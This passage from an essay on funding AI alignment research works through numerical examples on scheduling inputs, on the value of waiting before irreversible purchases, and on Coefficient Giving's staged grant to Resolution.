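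The schedule also shows where speed is worth paying for. An engineer who could finish the tools in three months instead of six would bring the project forward by three months in the second row, but not at all in the first, where everyone would still be waiting for the researchers. Recruiting experienced researchers who need only six months to prepare would save a year in either case.

A funder should include the time it takes to make its own decisions in the lead times. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, reports that its first conversation with Coefficient Giving led to a confirmed grant in six weeks. A slower foundation might take six months, and a project that first needs 18 months of training would then begin in month 24.

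### Allowing for inputs that come late

Researchers leave, software takes longer than engineers promise and developers postpone agreements, so a plan for every input to arrive on the same day will usually leave some of them idle. How early to schedule each input depends on which ones cost more to leave idle.

Suppose that a finished tool costs $40,000 for each month it sits idle, and that a team without its tool costs $200,000 a month. Let $p$ be the chance that the tool is ready first. If the funder starts the tool a little earlier, there is a chance $p$ that it just adds to the time the tool sits idle, at $40,000 a month. There is a chance $1-p$ that it shortens the team's wait, which saves $200,000 a month. Starting earlier is worthwhile until the two effects balance:

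$$p \times 40{,}000 = (1-p) \times 200{,}000$$

so

$$p = \frac{200{,}000}{200{,}000 + 40{,}000} \approx 0.83$$

Keeping the team waiting for the tool costs five times as much as leaving the tool unused until the team is ready, so the funder should aim for five-to-one odds, or an 83% chance, that the tool is ready first. A newspaper seller makes the same calculation when deciding how many copies to order, weighing the cost of unsold papers against the cost of disappointed customers.

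To turn the 83% into a date, the funder has to guess how far the schedule might slip. Suppose the gap between the tool's arrival and the team's is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three months. The tool should then be due about 2.9 months before the team, so work on it should start in month 9 rather than month 12. That lowers the expected cost of waiting from about $287,000 to $180,000. If the standard deviation were six months, the tool should be due nearly six months before the team.

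The target is fairly sensitive to the two monthly costs. If the team could do other useful work while waiting and lost only half its time, the wait would cost $100,000 a month and the target would fall to 71%. A tool that loses value as models change costs more to leave idle. A $1 million test suite that loses half its value in a year would lose about $56,000 in the first month, on top of the $40,000, and the target would fall to 68%.

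For compute, the two costs are often closer together. In the earlier example, 64 reserved GPUs cost about $92,000 a month and the team cost $120,000. The funder should aim for only a 57% chance that the GPUs are available before the team, so the two should be due at almost the same time.

### The option to wait

The fourth step is to ask whether the funder will soon learn something that affects a purchase. If so, waiting may be better even when the purchase already looks worthwhile.

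Suppose that a foundation can buy compute for a new research team for $10 million. There is a 60% chance that the team manages to hire enough people, in which case the compute produces research worth $16 million. If hiring fails, the foundation can resell the compute for $3 million. Buying now is worth

$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 3 - 10 = 0.8$$

million dollars. If the foundation waits until it knows how hiring has gone, it will buy only if hiring succeeds, which is worth

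$$0.6 \times (16 - 10) = 3.6$$

million dollars. Waiting is better by $2.8 million, before counting any cost of delay. This difference equals the 40% chance of failure times the $7 million that the foundation would lose on the resale.

Buying the compute now is better only if waiting has an expected cost of more than $2.8 million. A late purchase does harm only if there is a team to use the compute, so the loss when hiring succeeds would have to exceed about $4.7 million. An idle team costs $200,000 a month, so a loss that large would take about 23 months of delay. If the compute takes two months to arrive, the loss is only $400,000. The foundation should therefore wait, unless the research is so urgent that a late result would be worth far less.

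Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck are the economists best known for the theory behind this calculation. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from two features that most investments share: firms can't recover most of the money, and they can delay in order to learn more. A firm that invests now gives up the option to decide later with better information. Pindyck treats the loss of that option as a cost of investing, as relevant as the price of a machine or a factory. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, which cites Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, notes that the ordinary rule of investing whenever the expected return exceeds the cost works for deciding when to invest only if the investment is reversible.

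The resale price measures how reversible the purchase is. If the foundation could resell the compute for $8 million, buying now would be worth $2.8 million and waiting would gain only $0.8 million. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* likewise concludes that firms in general have more reason to invest now if they can sell the capital later, and less reason if they can buy more later.

Waiting is also useful only if the funder learns something from it. The foundation in the example learns how hiring has gone because somebody else is paying the recruiters. If every funder waited for the team to prove itself, nobody would hire the team. The funder should therefore start with the input that will reveal most about the others. Hiring first shows whether the compute will have users, while buying GPUs first shows very little about whether good researchers will come.

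Buying the compute first can be better if it helps to attract the researchers. Suppose that owning it raises the chance of successful hiring from 60% to 85%. Buying now is then worth $4.05 million, compared with $3.6 million for waiting. It is the better choice if the chance rises above about 82%. But a credible promise to buy the compute later might persuade the same researchers. If the promise alone raised the chance to 85%, waiting would be worth $5.1 million, more than either buying now or waiting without a promise.

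A funder can also pay for information directly. Pindyck (2008), in *Lectures on Real Options*, describes a project whose first phase costs $125 and has an even chance of success. If it succeeds, the firm can spend $1,000 on a second phase that earns $250 a year forever, for a net gain of $1,500 at a discount rate of 10%. If it fails, the firm stops. He values the project at $452, using a higher rate of 30% for the risky first year. If the firm had to commit to both phases at the start, the project would be worth only $67 on the same figures, because the firm would have to spend the $1,000 even after a failure.

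### Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, the $160 million it approved for Resolution, is in stages. Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads, describes $108 million as a base and the other $52 million as conditional on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Pirate Wires (2026) dates the grant's announcement to the second week of July 2026, about a month after Resolution was established.

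Resolution wants to put researchers from several areas into close-knit teams and give them plenty of compute. The compute budget will cover small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs, and AI models that help with theoretical work. A staged grant suits this plan because recruiting researchers takes longer than buying model queries or renting GPUs, and Resolution loses little if some of the compute money comes later.

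The conditional part protects Coefficient Giving from paying for a large organisation that never forms. Suppose that hiring has a 60% chance of success and that Resolution would have no good use for the $52 million if it failed. Staging then saves an average of $20.8 million, which Coefficient Giving can spend on other projects. But a successful team might have to wait while Coefficient Giving decides whether it has met the conditions. On these numbers, giving the whole sum at the start would be better only if the wait cost the team more than about $35 million. A less careful organisation given the whole sum at the start might also spend the $52 million simply because it had it.

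Tying the money to both hiring and compute needs also protects against an unbalanced organisation. Nobody could have known in July 2026 how those needs would change. If AI models became much cheaper, or the theorists needed fewer experiments than expected, Resolution could have a full staff and still not need all of the compute. If automated research worked better than expected, Resolution might need more compute and fewer people.

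The promise may also help with recruitment. Resolution says it pays well above the norm for non-profits and universities but can't match the equity that AI companies offer. A researcher considering leaving such a company will probably want to know that the team will have enough compute once it has grown. A conditional $52 million gives her some assurance, though less than money already received would.

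Two-thirds of the grant has no such protection. Resolution could hire badly or choose the wrong problems and still have $108 million to spend. Coefficient Giving presumably accepted this because a small first payment would have made it hard to recruit senior people, who need to know that their jobs will last. Coefficient Giving has made other large grants to groups with longer records, including more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, the safety non-profit. A funder can judge an established group by its past work, but it has to judge a new one by what happens after the first payment.

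The conditions also don't test whether the research is any good. An organisation can fill every post with capable people, use all of its compute and still make no progress on alignment. Resolution says it will either bring reliable alignment closer or find evidence of why it is hard. Such evidence could be valuable, but outsiders may find it difficult to distinguish that outcome from a failed project. Making a further payment depend on an independent review of the research would address this, but the best-qualified reviewers are the senior researchers the field is already short of.

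Making funding conditional on hiring can also distort who gets hired. Resolution's announcement doesn't say what counts as success, so the following numbers are invented. If the full $52 million depended on having 40 researchers by a certain date, and Resolution had 36, each of the last four hires would be worth $13 million to it, and it would be tempted to lower its standards. If each of the 40 hires released $1.3 million instead, the last four would be worth no more than the others. Coefficient Giving could also give less credit for hires from other safety groups than for hires from outside the field.

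Some of the risks are beyond Resolution's control. If it needs to inspect the inner workings of a closed model, the developer can refuse, regardless of how Resolution's hiring is going. Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only funder at first. Resolution hopes to raise money from others once it has shown that AI can help with alignment theory, but until then a change of priorities at Coefficient Giving could leave it with a large staff and no replacement funding. It plans to pass on a small part of the base to other alignment researchers and to shared infrastructure it depends on, but this won't diversify its own income.

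Staging can't recover lost time either. If Resolution took two years to hire the people it hoped to find in one, Coefficient Giving would still have the $52 million, but the research would be a year late. For a funder that thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, the delay may be a bigger loss than the money. The funder could reduce this risk by starting a second, smaller team on a different approach at the same time, though the two teams would compete for some of the same researchers.
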